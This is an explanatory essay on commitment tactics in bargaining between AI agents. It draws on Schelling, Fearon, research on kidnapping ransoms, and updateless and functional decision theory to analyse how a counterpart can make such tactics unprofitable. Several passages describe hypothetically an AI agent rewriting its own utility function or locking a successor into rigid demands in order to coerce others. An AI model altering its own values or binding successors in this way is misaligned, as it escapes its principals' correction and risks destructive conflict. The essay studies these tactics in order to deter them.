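# Refusing to Reward Commitment Tactics in Bargaining Between AI Agents

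## How an agent gains by making a stake indivisible

A commitment tactic in bargaining is a move by which one side deliberately gives up some of its freedom to compromise, so that the other side has to choose between poor terms and no deal. People use such tactics in wage talks, house sales and diplomacy, but their methods, such as making a public promise or keeping the boss out of reach, usually leave some room to back down. An AI agent might commit more thoroughly by rewriting its own goals, or by handing the negotiation to a successor that is unable to give way, and then letting its counterpart check the result. If two agents both do this, they can destroy what they were bargaining over, so some researchers have looked for policies that would make the move unprofitable.

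Suppose two agents, Alice and Bob, are dividing 10 units of something that comes in small pieces, such as money or computing power. If they can't agree on a split, there is conflict and both get 0, which economists call the disagreement outcome. Both prefer any split that gives each of them something, even if their own share is only 1 unit. Bargaining is hard because there are many such splits. The economist Thomas Schelling (1956), in *An Essay on Bargaining*, pointed out that at any point in such a range, at least one side would have settled for less, and the other side knows it. We can call 5 and 5 the fair split, since nothing in the example distinguishes Alice from Bob.

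Now Bob says he wants 8. Nothing binds him to that demand, so Alice can answer that she wants 5, and both of them know that Bob would take 5 over nothing. Bob then commits to turning down any split that gives him less than 8, in a way that he can't undo and that Alice can check. He might do this by changing what he wants, so that he ranks every deal worth less than 8 to him slightly below no deal.

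Before the change, the outcome could have been any split that left both sides with something. Afterward, every possible deal gives Bob at least 8, so Alice can get at most 2 rather than the 5 she was hoping for. If she considers only what is best for her from here on, she accepts, because 2 is better than 0. Bob can work this out in advance, so he binds himself to get 8 instead of the 5 he could expect otherwise.

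The units are still divisible, but Bob has made 8 of them all-or-nothing for himself alone to gain leverage. This is what "manufactured indivisibility" means. He has to leave Alice something, because she would lose nothing by refusing a demand for all 10. Arithmetically, he could leave her only a tiny amount, so 8 is a fairly cautious demand.

### Schelling and the power to bind oneself

This reasoning took its modern form in Schelling's essay, whose central claim is that "the power to constrain an adversary may depend on the power to bind oneself". Schelling recalled in *Bargaining as Binding Oneself* (1993) that he got the idea early, from reading reviews of the founding book of game theory rather than the book itself, and then saw regular examples of it during five years of foreign-aid and military negotiations.

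A buyer can strengthen its bargaining position by limiting its own options. Suppose a house is worth $20,000 to a buyer who would like to pay $16,000. Saying "I won't go above $16,000" persuades nobody, since it is false. The buyer can make it true by placing an enforceable bet with a third party that forfeits $5,000 if the buyer pays more than $16,000 for the house. At a price of $17,000, the buyer would then gain $3,000 on the house but lose $5,000 on the bet, so walking away is better. The same holds for every price above $16,000, so the seller can either take $16,000 or keep the house.

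Schelling noted that the tactic works only if the seller knows about the bet and the bet is hard to undo. If the seller doesn't know about it, the buyer gives up flexibility for nothing. Bets are often easy to undo, because the seller can find the third party and offer a modest sum to release the buyer. The tactic can also fail if the buyer commits to a price the seller can't accept, or if the seller keeps the house out of spite.

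One device in the essay looks much like software. A principal can send an agent whose instructions nobody can change in time, or whose incentives differ from the principal's. If a buyer's board has authorised $16,000 and can't meet again for months, the buyer's agent wins just by explaining this to the seller. All the devices in the essay leave the other party with what Schelling, borrowing a phrase from accident law, called the "last clear chance" to avoid disaster.

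The tactic can fail because the other party may be using it too. Schelling imagined negotiators who bargain by letter, with each offer binding once signed. If one signs an offer while the other's incompatible offer is still in the post, both are bound and no sale takes place, even though both wanted one.

Game theorists study this predicament as the game of Chicken. Two drivers head straight at each other, and each does best by holding course while the other swerves. If neither swerves, they crash. Alice and Bob are in the same position when each may either stay flexible or bind themselves to take at least 8 (Alice's share stands first in each cell):

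| | Bob stays flexible | Bob binds himself to 8 |
|---|---|---|
| **Alice stays flexible** | 5, 5 | 2, 8 |
| **Alice binds herself to 8** | 8, 2 | 0, 0 |

The two cells in which exactly one side has bound itself are Nash equilibria, meaning that neither side could do better by changing course alone. The table doesn't determine which of the two occurs, so the side that visibly binds itself first wins, like a driver in a game of chicken who throws the steering wheel out of the window. Each side therefore has a reason to commit before the other, which is called a commitment race.

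If they choose at the same moment, both may bind themselves and get nothing. Suppose Bob thinks there is a probability *p* that Alice has bound herself. Binding himself gives him 8(1 − *p*) on average, and staying flexible gives him 5(1 − *p*) + 2*p*. Binding himself is better whenever *p* is below 0.6, so he should do it even if he thinks it slightly more likely than not that Alice has done the same. The game has one more equilibrium, in which each side binds itself 60% of the time. Both sides then bind themselves in 36% of cases, and each averages 3.2 units, when both could have had 5 by staying flexible.

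### Why indivisible stakes are an odd cause of conflict

Political scientists have argued about indivisible stakes for decades, mostly in connection with war. Fearon (1995), in *Rationalist explanations for war*, asked why rational states ever fight when some settlement would have spared both sides the losses of fighting. Suppose two states are dividing $100, and either can start a war that would cost each side $20 and give each an even chance of winning the whole sum. War is then worth $30 to each (half of 100, less 20), so both would do better with any split that gives each side between $31 and $69.

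Fearon found three logically coherent explanations for war. States may have private information, for instance about their strength, and reasons to misrepresent it. They may be unable to trust each other to keep a bargain. Or the stake may be indivisible, so that none of the few possible settlements falls within the range that both sides prefer to war.

Fearon thought the last of these the least convincing. Most disputes involve many issues, and even where the main prize is a single object, the side that gets it can compensate the other with money or concessions elsewhere, or the two can take turns or draw lots. The dispute behind the Franco-Prussian War was over which prince should sit on the Spanish throne, and in principle two candidates could have alternated, though nobody would have accepted that. Fearon concluded that when an issue can't be divided, the cause is usually domestic politics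 or something similar, and seldom the issue itself. Powell (2006), in *War as a Commitment Problem*, went further and argued that even when a stake is physically indivisible, there is always some peaceful arrangement that both sides prefer to fighting, so the obstacle is getting them to honour it.

This seems right as an account of how stakes become indivisible by accident, but it applies much less to Bob. He could take his 8 units and pay Alice 3 back in some other currency, which would return them to the fair split. But he bound himself precisely to avoid doing that, and a careful Bob will word the restriction so that it rules out compensation too. If he forgets to, Alice has something to bargain over again, just as the house seller could buy off the third party. Fearon's remedies are for cases where both sides would be glad to remove the indivisibility, whereas Bob wants to keep it.

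In the literature on war, Powell cites Stacie Goddard's argument that whether a territory seems indivisible depends on how the parties justify their claims to it while they bargain. Bob makes the stake indivisible in one step. A government can do the same slowly, and perhaps without quite meaning to, by telling its public for years that a province is sacred.

### What AI agents may add

People can usually back out of their commitments, because a board can hold an emergency meeting and the public forgets what was promised. AI agents may be able to make commitments that are harder to escape. *A high-level model of AI bargaining*, published by Anthony DiGiovanni in June 2026, offers convenient terms for describing them. It divides the interaction at a time *T*. Before *T*, each agent may restrict how it will bargain later, open or close the channels through which it learns what the other has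 done, or simply prepare, for instance by thinking longer. After *T*, the agents make their demands. If the demands are compatible, the agents divide the resource accordingly. If not, each does whatever it has said it would do when bargaining fails.

In DiGiovanni's model, *T* is the first moment at which each agent knows which program the other has settled on, where a program is the procedure an agent follows after *T*. Programs can be conditional. Under one of DiGiovanni's examples, an agent demands everything if it can prove that the other side would eventually give in, and otherwise accepts no less than half. A change to an agent's values or decision procedure also counts as a commitment. The model makes two large simplifications. Every commitment is fully credible, and only two agents are involved, so reputation plays no part. But the model doesn't assume that agents guess each other's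 commitments correctly, so their commitments can collide.

In these terms, Bob restricts himself to "at least 8" in the phase before *T*. Alice's program is "accept anything better than conflict", and after *T* their demands are compatible, with 8 going to Bob and 2 to Alice.

The most direct way for an AI agent to bind itself is to edit its own values. Miller, Yampolskiy and Häggström (2020) argue in *An AGI Modifying Its Utility Function in Violation of the Orthogonality Thesis* that a general AI might have a practical motive to modify its utility function, the measure of what it is trying to achieve, because doing so could help it bargain, make threats and resist blackmail. This works only if others can observe at least part of the function, since a change Alice can't see has no effect on her.

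Developers can already give agents narrow bargaining dispositions, at least roughly. In *Implementing surrogate goals for safer bargaining in LLM-based agents*, Oesterheld, Riché and colleagues (2026) tried to make agents built on language models respond to a threat to burn money exactly as they would to a threat against their user. Across 101 scenarios, fine-tuning (further training on examples) and a method that split the task into separate prompts both worked far better than plain instructions. Their purpose was protective, the opposite of Bob's. The experiments measured how the models responded to threats, but did not measure whether a suspicious counterpart would believe that they would respond that way.

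An agent can also bind its successors. In its 2026 research agenda, the Center on Long-Term Risk, a research group concerned with conflict between AI systems, describes two AIs that can each lock a successor into demanding 60% of a contested resource. If each AI needs time to verify what the other has locked in, both may commit before either finds out, as in Schelling's example of the crossed letters.

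The main difficulty is letting the other side verify the restriction. An agent might show its code, but *Conditional Recall* (2025) notes that this works less well if the other side can't inspect all of it or if the agent can modify it afterward. According to *Commitment and credibility in multipolar AI scenarios* (2020), systems trained by current methods may stay as opaque to one another as human brains are, and even an agent that rebuilt itself to be readable could have tampered with its surroundings beforehand. The essay also argues that threats are likely to be harder to make credible than offers of cooperation, since verification often takes effort from both parties and the target of a threat has little reason to help. It makes an exception for crude automatic devices, which suit threats well.

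*Proof-Carrying Contracts* (Ciliberto, Rudi and Tassi, 2026) describes a sandbox for agents, called the Airlock, that narrows this gap. Before the agent can make a payment or a booking, it must supply a mathematical proof that the action keeps the agreed contract, and a small program checks the proof. Both parties can confirm that the Airlock is the one they expect through remote attestation, which verifies what software a machine is running. Given some assumptions about the software and the tools, the contract's clauses hold whatever the agent wants.

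The running example is benign, with a travel agency's agent booking a family's trip on a budget of 2,000 euros. But an owner can also bind its own agent this way, and since a clause can be any precise statement, "Accept no division that gives Bob less than 8" looks no harder to write than a spending cap. The construction covers only one agent under one contract, so Bob's owner would still have to persuade Alice that no second agent could arrive with softer terms.

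Alice could try to avoid learning of Bob's commitment. If she can't receive his message, it can't influence her decision, and Bob has no reason to commit if he knows this in time. Schelling warned that being out of town when the messenger arrives does no good once the other side has committed.

The remaining question is what Alice would do if she did look. DiGiovanni remarks that Bob would only want to lock in a high demand if he expected it to influence her. Binding himself gets him 8 instead of 5 if she accepts but 0 if she refuses, so he stays flexible if he knows she would refuse. But whenever Bob has bound himself anyway, Alice gives up 2 units by refusing. She also doesn't have to respond by demanding 8 herself, which is the only kind of firmness the Chicken table allows her. Which policy for Alice would make Bob's commitment a bad move, and how much would she lose by following it?

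## Flat refusal: binding oneself never to accept less than a fair share

The simplest such policy is flat refusal, which means never taking less than the fair split. Alice decides to turn down any deal worth less than 5 to her, whatever Bob has committed to. She doesn't insist on more than 5, so Bob can still get the 5 he was hoping for if he stays flexible. If he also knows her policy, she never has to refuse anything, so she loses nothing by having it.

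Flat refusal is also a much safer commitment than demanding 8, because two agents who both insist on 5 can still reach a deal, provided they agree that 5 is the fair share. If both demand 8, they get nothing. Adding flat refusal to the Chicken table as a third option creates a new equilibrium in which both agents insist on 5 and get it.

### How many refusers it takes

Bob often can't tell whether a responder will refuse or concede. Suppose that a share *a* of responders refuse and the rest concede. If he binds himself to a demand of *x*, he gets *x* from each responder who concedes and loses *c* in a conflict with each one who refuses. In the running example *c* is 0, but it could be higher, for instance if he used up computing power on the conflict. On average his demand earns him *x*(1 − *a*) − *ac*. Asking for half earns him 5, because everyone accepts that.

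The demand fails to pay when *x*(1 − *a*) − *ac* is less than 5. Rearranged, the condition is:

*a* > (*x* − 5) / (*x* + *c*)

For a demand of 8 with costless conflict, this comes to 3/8, so Bob is better off asking for half once more than 37.5% of responders refuse. If conflict costs him 2, the threshold falls to 3/10. The same formula covers smaller and larger demands:

| Bob's demand | Refusers needed if conflict costs him 0 | Refusers needed if conflict costs him 2 |
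|---|---|---|
| 5.5 | 9% | 7% |
| 8 | 37.5% | 30% |
| 10 | 50% | 42% |

Small demands are easy to deter, because Bob is risking 5 units to gain half a unit. A total demand is the hardest, and even there it is enough for just over half of responders to refuse. (The last row assumes that those who concede would do so for nothing. In practice Bob would leave them a sliver.)

However, a refusal rate that deters one demand may not deter a larger one. Suppose 40% refuse. Binding himself to 8 now earns Bob only 4.8 on average, so that demand isn't worthwhile, but a demand for very nearly 10 earns him almost 6. Flat refusers turn down 5.5 and 10 alike, so demanding more doesn't increase his risk of meeting one. Unless the conceders would reject very small shares, the refusal rate must therefore be high enough to deter the largest demand. Responders could remove this incentive to demand more by refusing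 large demands more often than small ones, which is the idea behind graded refusal.

The effect of refusing also depends on whether Bob can tell responders apart. If he can't, then once there are enough refusers, they protect everybody, including the conceders. Below that threshold, a refuser gets 0 where a conceder gets 2, so only the refusers bear the loss. If Bob can tell them apart, for instance by reading Alice's code, the threshold no longer matters. He binds himself only against conceders, so Alice's refusal protects only her.

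### Why Bob might not believe her

So far we have assumed that refusers follow through. But once Bob has committed to leaving Alice only 2, she still does better by accepting 2 than by refusing and getting 0, and Bob knows this. Her announcement that she never accepts less than 5 therefore gives him no reason not to commit.

Game theorists call this a non-credible threat. When Bob moves first, the game has one equilibrium in which he binds himself and Alice concedes, and another in which he stays flexible because she would refuse. Alice prefers the second, where she never has to carry out her threat. Standard theory rules it out because it accepts only equilibria in which each player would still want to follow their plan at every point the game could reach, and Alice wouldn't want to follow hers if Bob bound himself.

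Schelling saw the same difficulty in any threat that would hurt the person making it. That person doesn't want to carry out the threat but has a reason to be bound to it, because "the threat and not its fulfillment gains the end". Alice can therefore use Bob's own methods. Suppose she signs an enforceable contract to pay a third party 5 units if she ever accepts a share below 5. Accepting Bob's offer of 2 would now leave her with −3, while refusing would leave her with 0. Refusing is likewise her best response to any other offer below 5. The contract has the same weakness as Schelling's house bet, since Bob may be able to pay the third party to release her.

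She could instead hand the negotiation to someone who has more to lose by giving in. Schelling's example is a car insurer. A private driver who threatens to go to court over a small claim isn't very convincing, because the case would be more trouble than it is worth. An insurance company is more convincing, because it will face many more claims and a reputation for backing down would hurt it in those.

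The insurer's strength comes from its reputation, and Alice can also use reputation directly. She gives up 2 today by refusing Bob, but she gains 3 from each later counterpart who stays flexible because of it, since she gets 5 instead of 2. Deterring one demand therefore more than makes up for the refusal. But later counterparts have to hear what happened, and Schelling noted that this requires both the opening position and the final outcome to be public. If the talks are secret, or if Alice has few negotiations left, reputation gives her little reason to hold out. Some decision theorists think an agent could refuse dependably without any of these devices, by being disposed to follow the policy it would have chosen beforehand.

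### Bob has to know before he binds himself

Even a perfectly binding refusal does nothing for Alice if Bob learns of it too late. The outcomes depend on what he believes when he decides whether to commit (Alice's share again stands first):

| When Bob decides | Alice's policy is to concede | Alice's policy is to refuse |
|---|---|---|
| He knows her policy | 2, 8 | 5, 5 |
| He doesn't know it and expects her to concede | 2, 8 | 0, 0 |
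| He doesn't know it and expects her to refuse | 5, 5 | 5, 5 |

Compared with conceding, refusal gains Alice 3 units if Bob knows about it and loses her 2 if he wrongly expects her to give in. If he expects refusal anyway, her policy makes no difference. Suppose he learns her policy in time with probability *k*, and otherwise takes her for a conceder. Refusal then gives her 5*k* on average, against 2 for conceding, so it is worth adopting when *k* is above 0.4. That threshold is fairly low, but an agent that refuses in secret when most others concede will lose 2 units each time it is mistaken for a conceder. Its refusal hurts the other side and may teach others something if they hear of it, but it gains the agent nothing in that negotiation.

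Schelling collected everyday cases in which people commit themselves before the other side acts. Police departments issued officers with numbered traffic tickets that couldn't be erased. An officer who wrote down the licence number before speaking to the driver made any threat from the driver pointless. Some trucks carried signs saying that the driver had no control over the alarm and lock. Without the sign, the lock would make a robbery fail but wouldn't stop a robber from trying. Schelling thought that genuine obstinacy might work best, since it is more convincing than feigned obstinacy, but he added that both sides lose if it fails to convince and the other side commits anyway.

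A formal model of terrorism by Gratton, Shen and a co-author (2013) has a similar result. A government and a terrorist negotiate, and if that fails, they fight a war of attrition, each unsure how tough the other is. The terrorist is less likely to start a conflict against a government that looks tougher. But after a first attack, the government's expected payoff no longer depends on how tough it looked, so in this model a reputation for toughness helps only before the first attack.

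Alice therefore has a reason to settle her policy early and show it, just as Bob does with his. If she binds herself only after he has bound himself, she makes conflict certain. If they bind themselves at the same moment, neither can react to the other.

### Governments that refuse to pay kidnappers

The closest thing to a long human trial of flat refusal is the policy of making no concessions to kidnappers, which a few governments have declared for decades. Like Bob, a kidnapper makes the other side choose between poor terms and a disaster.

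Jenkins (2018) recounts the origin of the American no-concessions policy in *Does the U.S. No-Concessions Policy Deter Kidnappings of Americans?*, a review for the RAND Corporation. In March 1973 the Black September group seized diplomats in Khartoum and demanded the release of several prisoners, including the man who had killed Robert Kennedy. President Nixon told a press conference that the United States would not give in to blackmail. The captors heard the news and within hours murdered two Americans and a Belgian. Nixon's answer about one demand then became general policy. Whether or not that policy protected later diplomats, Nixon gave his answer too late to deter the kidnapping in Khartoum.

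Lapan and Sandler (1988), in *To Bargain or Not To Bargain*, asked when a government would want to bind itself in this way. Sandler and Arce (2003), in *Terrorism & game theory*, described the model. The government first chooses how much to spend on security, which determines how likely an attempt to take hostages is to fail. The terrorists then weigh their chances of seizing someone and of winning concessions, and they attack if the expected payoff is positive. There are four possible outcomes: no attack, a failed attack, a successful attack with concessions, and a successful attack without them.

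In this model, a pledge never to negotiate prevents attacks only under four strict conditions. The terrorists must believe the pledge. They must gain only from concessions, not from publicity or martyrdom. The government must know in advance what refusing will cost it. It must also spend enough on security that attempts to take hostages fail, in which case the pledge would add little. Sandler and Arce regard each condition as doubtful in practice.

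The condition about knowing the cost matters most for Alice. A government makes its pledge before it knows who the hostage will be. If the kidnappers seize someone important enough, refusing is worse than giving in, and the government breaks its pledge. Sandler and Arce mention the Reagan administration, which traded arms for three hostages in 1985 and 1986, and Israel, which was prepared to exchange prisoners for the schoolchildren seized at Maalot in 1974. In the running example, Alice always loses 2 by refusing. If that figure varied from case to case, and her refusal were only a habit, Bob would pick the cases where refusing hurt her most.

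Sandler and Arce conclude that a government would need something like a constitutional amendment, or a heavy penalty on itself, to remove its power to back down. Italy and Colombia tried to bind the families instead, by outlawing ransom payments. According to Chatham House's *We do not negotiate with terrorists* (2022), the bans didn't work. Families lost state support and reported fewer kidnappings. Presumably many kept paying, since a ban doesn't make parents less willing to pay.

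#### Evidence that concessions invite more kidnappings

The strongest estimates in favour of refusal come from Brandt, George and Sandler (2016), in *Why concessions should not be made to terrorist kidnappers*. They modelled the number of kidnappings as random counts around an underlying rate and estimated from the data when that rate changed. They compared three groups of countries: the United States and Britain, the European Union without Britain, and ten countries with a reputation for paying, including France, Germany, Italy and Spain. From 2001 to 2013, kidnappers' success in winning concessions led to between 64% and 87% more kidnappings, depending on the group. From 1978 to 2013, the range was 26% to 57%.

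In *Study says paying terrorist kidnappers doesn't pay off* (Horner, 2016), Sandler summed this up as "trading one for one", meaning that each hostage a government buys back leads to roughly one more. Sandler didn't think refusal made anyone safe. The United States had 84 victims after 2001, more than any other country, and Sandler expected Americans to remain the main target whatever their government did. The estimate is that there would have been even more American victims if it had paid.

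*Negotiating with terrorists*, an earlier study by Arin, Feess and Reich (2011), gives similar evidence. It covers 1,448 kidnappings, hijackings and sieges in 125 countries between 1978 and 2005. Governments negotiated in about a third of them, and the terrorists got at least part of what they wanted in 16%. The study measured the intensity of terror by combining the numbers of incidents, hostages and deaths, and controlled for lasting differences between countries. A 1% rise in the rate of negotiation was associated with a rise of about 0.7% in this measure. For successful negotiations the rise was only about 0.4%, so agreeing to talk seemed to do more harm than making concessions. Arin and colleagues suggest that talks raise hopes. They found no sign that terrorists who met with refusal turned to bombings instead. But in monthly data for three countries, negotiation was associated with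 more terror in Iraq and Lebanon and less in Colombia.

Some of these effects may have little to do with incentives, because a ransom also pays for the next operation. Lohse and Nyga looked for this funding effect in West Africa between 2017 and 2023. Insight Threat Intelligence's summary of their work, *How Much Bang for the Buck?*, reports that attacks rose in number or severity within about 90 days after two of the ransoms that went to the jihadist group JNIM. Two cases are weak evidence, but if money drives part of the increase, the studies overstate how much kidnappers respond to a government's policy itself.

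#### Evidence that refusal does not deter

Jenkins, who had studied the question at RAND since the 1970s, found the case for deterrence much less convincing. One international database lists 356 Americans kidnapped between 1970 and 2016: 78 in the 1970s, 66 in the 1980s, 118 in the 1990s (with one year's data missing), 48 in the 2000s and 46 from 2010 to 2016. These counts show no apparent effect of a policy that began in 1973, though with about eight cases a year an effect would be hard to detect. The same database lists 149 British, 143 French and 108 German victims, so the United States and Britain, the two countries that most clearly refuse to pay, head the list.

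Jenkins gives three reasons why refusal might not deter kidnappers. They may not know about the policy. Eighteen of the 356 victims were taken by remote tribal groups or by individuals, some of them mentally disturbed, who had probably never heard of it. They may know about it but not believe it, which was reasonable after the arms sales to Iran. Or they may not care, which Jenkins thinks matters most. A gang that expects the victim's employer to pay has no reason to care whether Washington would, and a group that wants publicity gets it either way. *Beyond Ransom and Political Concessions?* adds that a vast number of kidnappings lead to no demand.

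In Argentina, the government's refusal to give in seems to have led guerrillas to target companies instead, which paid. Ransom demands rose from tens of thousands of dollars to tens of millions. Brazil's government gave in from the start, and demands rose there too, from 15 prisoners for the American ambassador in 1969 to 70 for the Swiss ambassador at the end of 1970. But Uruguay's government refused, and kidnappings continued there as well. By the mid-1970s, kidnappings had declined in all three countries, which Jenkins attributes to the destruction of the groups responsible, often by brutal means.

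Refusing to pay ransom seems to make things worse for people already in captivity. New America's *To Pay Ransom or Not to Pay Ransom?* (2017) covers 1,185 Western hostages taken since 2001. Jihadist groups freed 81% of their hostages from EU countries other than Britain, but only 33% of the British and 25% of the Americans. Jenkins cautions that jihadists' hatred of the United States probably accounts for part of the difference. New America found no clear link between a country's ransom policy and how many of its citizens were taken.

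These findings conflict less than they seem to, because the studies measured different things. New America compared totals across countries, which depend heavily on how many of a country's citizens live in dangerous places. Brandt and colleagues asked how each group's kidnappings changed after kidnappers had won concessions, which is closer to what we want to know. Their method has a weakness too, because, as Jenkins points out, al-Qaeda's kidnappers were active in those years in former French North Africa, where Europeans were easier to find than Americans. Jenkins also judges, while admitting that the basis is weak, that the evidence that concessions encourage kidnapping is better than the evidence that refusal deters it, and this seems about right.

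### From kidnappers to AI agents

Bob should be easier to deter than a kidnapper, because he gives up a fair deal worth 5 by binding himself, whereas a kidnapper who stays at home gets nothing from the government. With 0 in place of 5 in the earlier formula, a demand leaves the kidnapper worse off only when *a* exceeds *x* / (*x* + *c*). For a demand of 8 and a conflict cost of 2, more than 80% of responders have to refuse, compared with 30% in Bob's case. If the kidnapper loses nothing when refused, even 99% isn't enough.

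This may explain why the human evidence is so weak. Jenkins reports that from 2001 to 2013 kidnappers won concessions in 10.7% of cases involving Americans and 23.8% of cases involving citizens of the ten paying countries. Kidnappers therefore usually won nothing even from the countries that sometimes paid. At the higher rate, kidnapping is worthwhile if a concession is worth more than about three times what the kidnappers lose from a refusal, and at the lower rate, more than about eight times. Both conditions are easy to meet where the police are ineffective and a single ransom can run to millions.

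The problem of kidnappers who don't care also has a counterpart here. Suppose conflict with Alice is worth something to Bob, perhaps because other agents are watching and will take his next commitment more seriously. If it is worth 1 unit, the share of refusers needed to deter a demand of 8 rises from 3/8 to 3/7. If it is worth 5 or more, no amount of refusal will deter him, because he does at least as well from conflict as from a fair deal.

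AI agents might do better than governments at making a refusal known and believed. If Bob's owner can bind him with a machine-checked contract, Alice's owner can use one to bind her to accept no less than 5, and let Bob verify it. Bob would then know about her refusal and believe it, but only if he checks before he commits.

But a contract that binds Alice may not bind the people she represents. If the alternative to Bob's demand is getting nothing, her owner has the same reason to give in that the Reagan administration had, and Bob can take his demand straight to the owner, as the Argentine guerrillas took theirs to the companies. Refusal holds only if Bob knows that nobody is both able and willing to give in on Alice's behalf.

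Kidnappers also differ from Bob in that they can change their minds. In 1971 Turkey refused to pay for four American airmen, and the captors released them and fled when they thought soldiers were closing in. Guerrillas in Uruguay released an American agricultural adviser who had suffered a heart attack. The statistics on hostages therefore include some refusals that ended well even after the kidnapper had acted. If Bob has truly rewritten himself, he can't relent, and Alice gets 0 every time her refusal fails to deter him.

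## Updateless refusal: acting on the policy one would have chosen beforehand

Alice would have to arrange a contract, a hired negotiator or a reputation before Bob moves. Suppose she has arranged none of these and has never considered how to deal with an agent like Bob. She now learns that he has bound himself to take at least 8. Some decision theorists think she should still refuse, although refusing gets her 0 and accepting gets her 2.

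On this view, Alice should ask which policy would have been best for her before she knew what Bob had done, and then follow it. If agents like Bob bind themselves only against responders they expect to give in, refusing was the better policy because it would have got her 5, so she refuses now. Decision theorists call an agent that chooses this way updateless. It knows what Bob has done, but doesn't let that change its judgment of which policy is best.

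### Why a causal reasoner gives in

The case for accepting rests on causal decision theory, which *Characterising Decision Theories with Mechanised Causal Graphs* (2023) reduces to a slogan: "Choose the action with the best causal effect." Alice imagines accepting and then imagines refusing. Bob has bound himself in both cases, since nothing she does now can change the past, so she takes the 2. In symbols, she picks the action *a* with the highest value of

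E(*V* | do(action = *a*), *x*)

Here E is a probability-weighted average, *V* is the value of the outcome to her, and *x* is what she has observed. The "do" means she imagines changing her action and anything it would cause, while the rest of the world stays as it is.

But Bob may have bound himself only because he predicted that Alice would reason like this. If so, her reasoning influenced his decision to commit, and she ignores that influence when she treats his commitment as fixed.

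*Towards a New Decision Theory* (Wei Dai, 2009) first stated what became updateless decision theory. Dai imagined an AI whose decision algorithm takes in everything the AI has seen and returns a choice. The algorithm may be running in more than one place, for instance inside a program that someone uses to predict the AI. Since it returns the same choice for the same input wherever it runs, the AI should pick the choice with the best results across all these places.

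Dai applied this to a puzzle called counterfactual mugging. A very good predictor named Omega tosses a fair coin. After heads, Omega asks the AI for $100. After tails, Omega gives the AI $10,000, but only if it predicts that the AI would have paid after heads. The AI starts with $100, and the coin lands heads. A causal reasoner keeps the money, because the coin has already landed. Dai's algorithm still counts the tails case, so it pays. If Omega predicts perfectly, an AI that would pay after heads ends up with $5,050 on average, and one that wouldn't ends up with $100. Paying would be worthwhile even if it raised the chance of a favourable prediction by just over one percentage point.

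For Alice, meeting a Bob who has bound himself is like seeing heads, and she loses 2 by refusing. Meeting a Bob who stays flexible because he expects her to refuse is like seeing tails.

Dai's first version chose separately for each input. McAllister (2011), in *Wei Dai's Updateless Decision Theory*, set out a later version in which the agent first chooses a whole policy *f*, a list of what it would do for everything it might observe. Each policy gets a score:

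EU(*f*) = Σ *M*(*f*, *E*) *U*(*E*)

The sum runs over the ways the world might go. *M*(*f*, *E*) is the probability the agent assigns to the course of events *E* if it follows *f*, and *U*(*E*) is how good that course would be. The agent then looks up what the best policy prescribes for the observation it has made. That observation plays no part in choosing the policy, so the news about Bob doesn't change which policy an updateless Alice follows.

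### Functional decision theory and blackmail

A closely related theory comes from Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*. Their agent treats its decision as the output of a mathematical function and asks which output would lead to the best outcome. It therefore maximises

E(*V* | do(output of the decision function on *x* = *a*))

This agent imagines changing the output of its decision function, and with it the behaviour of anything else that computes or models that function, whereas a causal reasoner imagines changing only its action. Yudkowsky and Soares call this link subjunctive dependence. They compare it to two calculators on opposite sides of the globe that both add 6288 and 1048. Neither calculator causes the other's answer, but it would make little sense to imagine the sum coming out differently on only one of them. If Bob has a good model of Alice, his prediction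 of her action is linked to her decision in the same way.

This formula also uses the observation *x* differently. A causal reasoner holds *x* fixed in every world it imagines, whereas a functional decision theorist uses *x* only to identify which output to imagine changing, namely the function's output for *x*. The functional decision theorist can therefore imagine worlds in which it would have seen something else.

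One of their examples, mechanical blackmail, closely resembles Bob's tactic. A blackmailer writes a program that will publish a secret, costing her and her victim $1,000,000 each. Once the program is running, she can't stop it. It stops only if the victim pays $1,000 within 24 hours. She doesn't want the secret out either, so she starts the program only if she predicts that the victim will pay.

A causal reasoner who receives the blackmail letter pays, since losing $1,000 is better than losing $1,000,000. The blackmailer can predict this, so causal reasoners make good victims, and they would pay in advance for a way to bind themselves to refuse. An agent that follows functional decision theory refuses even after receiving the letter. It reasons that if it were to pay, the blackmailer would have foreseen the payment and sent the letter, whereas if it were to refuse, she would almost certainly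 never have sent it.

If the blackmailer predicts perfectly, the refuser never receives a letter. But suppose 0.09% of the time she wrongly expects a refuser to pay. Refusing then costs $900 on average, less than the $1,000 a payer always loses, so the agent refuses even though it knows she has made a mistake in its case. If the error rate is above 0.1%, the agent pays, so functional decision theory isn't a rule against giving in.

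It also matters whether the harm depends on the victim's policy. In another of their examples, a homeowner has heard a rumour of termites that would do $1,000,000 of damage. An honest predictor who knows whether the rumour is true sends a letter asking for $1,000. The predictor sends it only if the house is sound and the owner will pay, or if the house has termites and the owner won't pay. Paying is therefore evidence that the house is sound, so followers of evidential decision theory pay, because they choose the action they would be happiest to learn they had taken. A functional decision theorist keeps the money, because the decision doesn't affect whether the house has termites.

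Bob's rigidity, like the termites, may not depend on Alice's policy. If he needs 8 units for reasons that have nothing to do with her, a policy of refusing wouldn't have made him more flexible. She should then accept the 2, provided she can tell this case from one where he committed to demanding 8 because he expected her to give in.

### How the answer depends on what Alice expected

Alice's best policy depends on how she expects counterparts to respond to it. Let *k* now be the probability that a responder known to concede meets a Bob who has bound himself to 8, and let *r* be the same probability for a responder known to refuse. Otherwise, Bob stays flexible and they split the stake evenly.

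A conceder gets 5(1 − *k*) + 2*k* on average, which simplifies to 5 − 3*k*. A refuser gets 5(1 − *r*). Refusing is therefore the better policy only when

*r* < 3*k*/5

Suppose Alice thinks that 80% of counterparts would bind themselves against a conceder and only 10% against a refuser. Conceding is then worth 2.6 and refusing 4.5, so she refuses. Other expectations lead to other answers:

| What Alice expects of her counterparts | *k* | *r* | Conceding | Refusing |
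|---|---|---|---|---|
| Most bind themselves, but only against conceders | 0.8 | 0.1 | 2.6 | 4.5 |
| Most bind themselves against everyone | 0.8 | 0.7 | 2.6 | 1.5 |
| Few bind themselves, and most of those do so against everyone | 0.1 | 0.08 | 4.7 | 4.6 |

The first two rows have the same *k*, so if Alice knew only how often conceders meet firm demands, she couldn't tell which row she was in. She also needs to know what would happen under a different policy, and she may never have seen that.

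We can also calculate the effect of refusing by looking at two kinds of counterpart. Refusing gains Alice 3 units with each counterpart who would have bound himself only against a conceder, and loses her 2 with each one who binds himself regardless. In the first row, 70% are of the first kind and 10% are of the second, so on average refusing gains her 2.1 units and loses her 0.2.

Alice's policy of refusing benefits her only in negotiations where Bob stays flexible, and in those she has nothing to refuse. If Bob knows her policy and has bound himself anyway, he would have done so whatever her policy was. Alice can work this out as soon as she sees his demand, but if she is updateless, she still refuses it.

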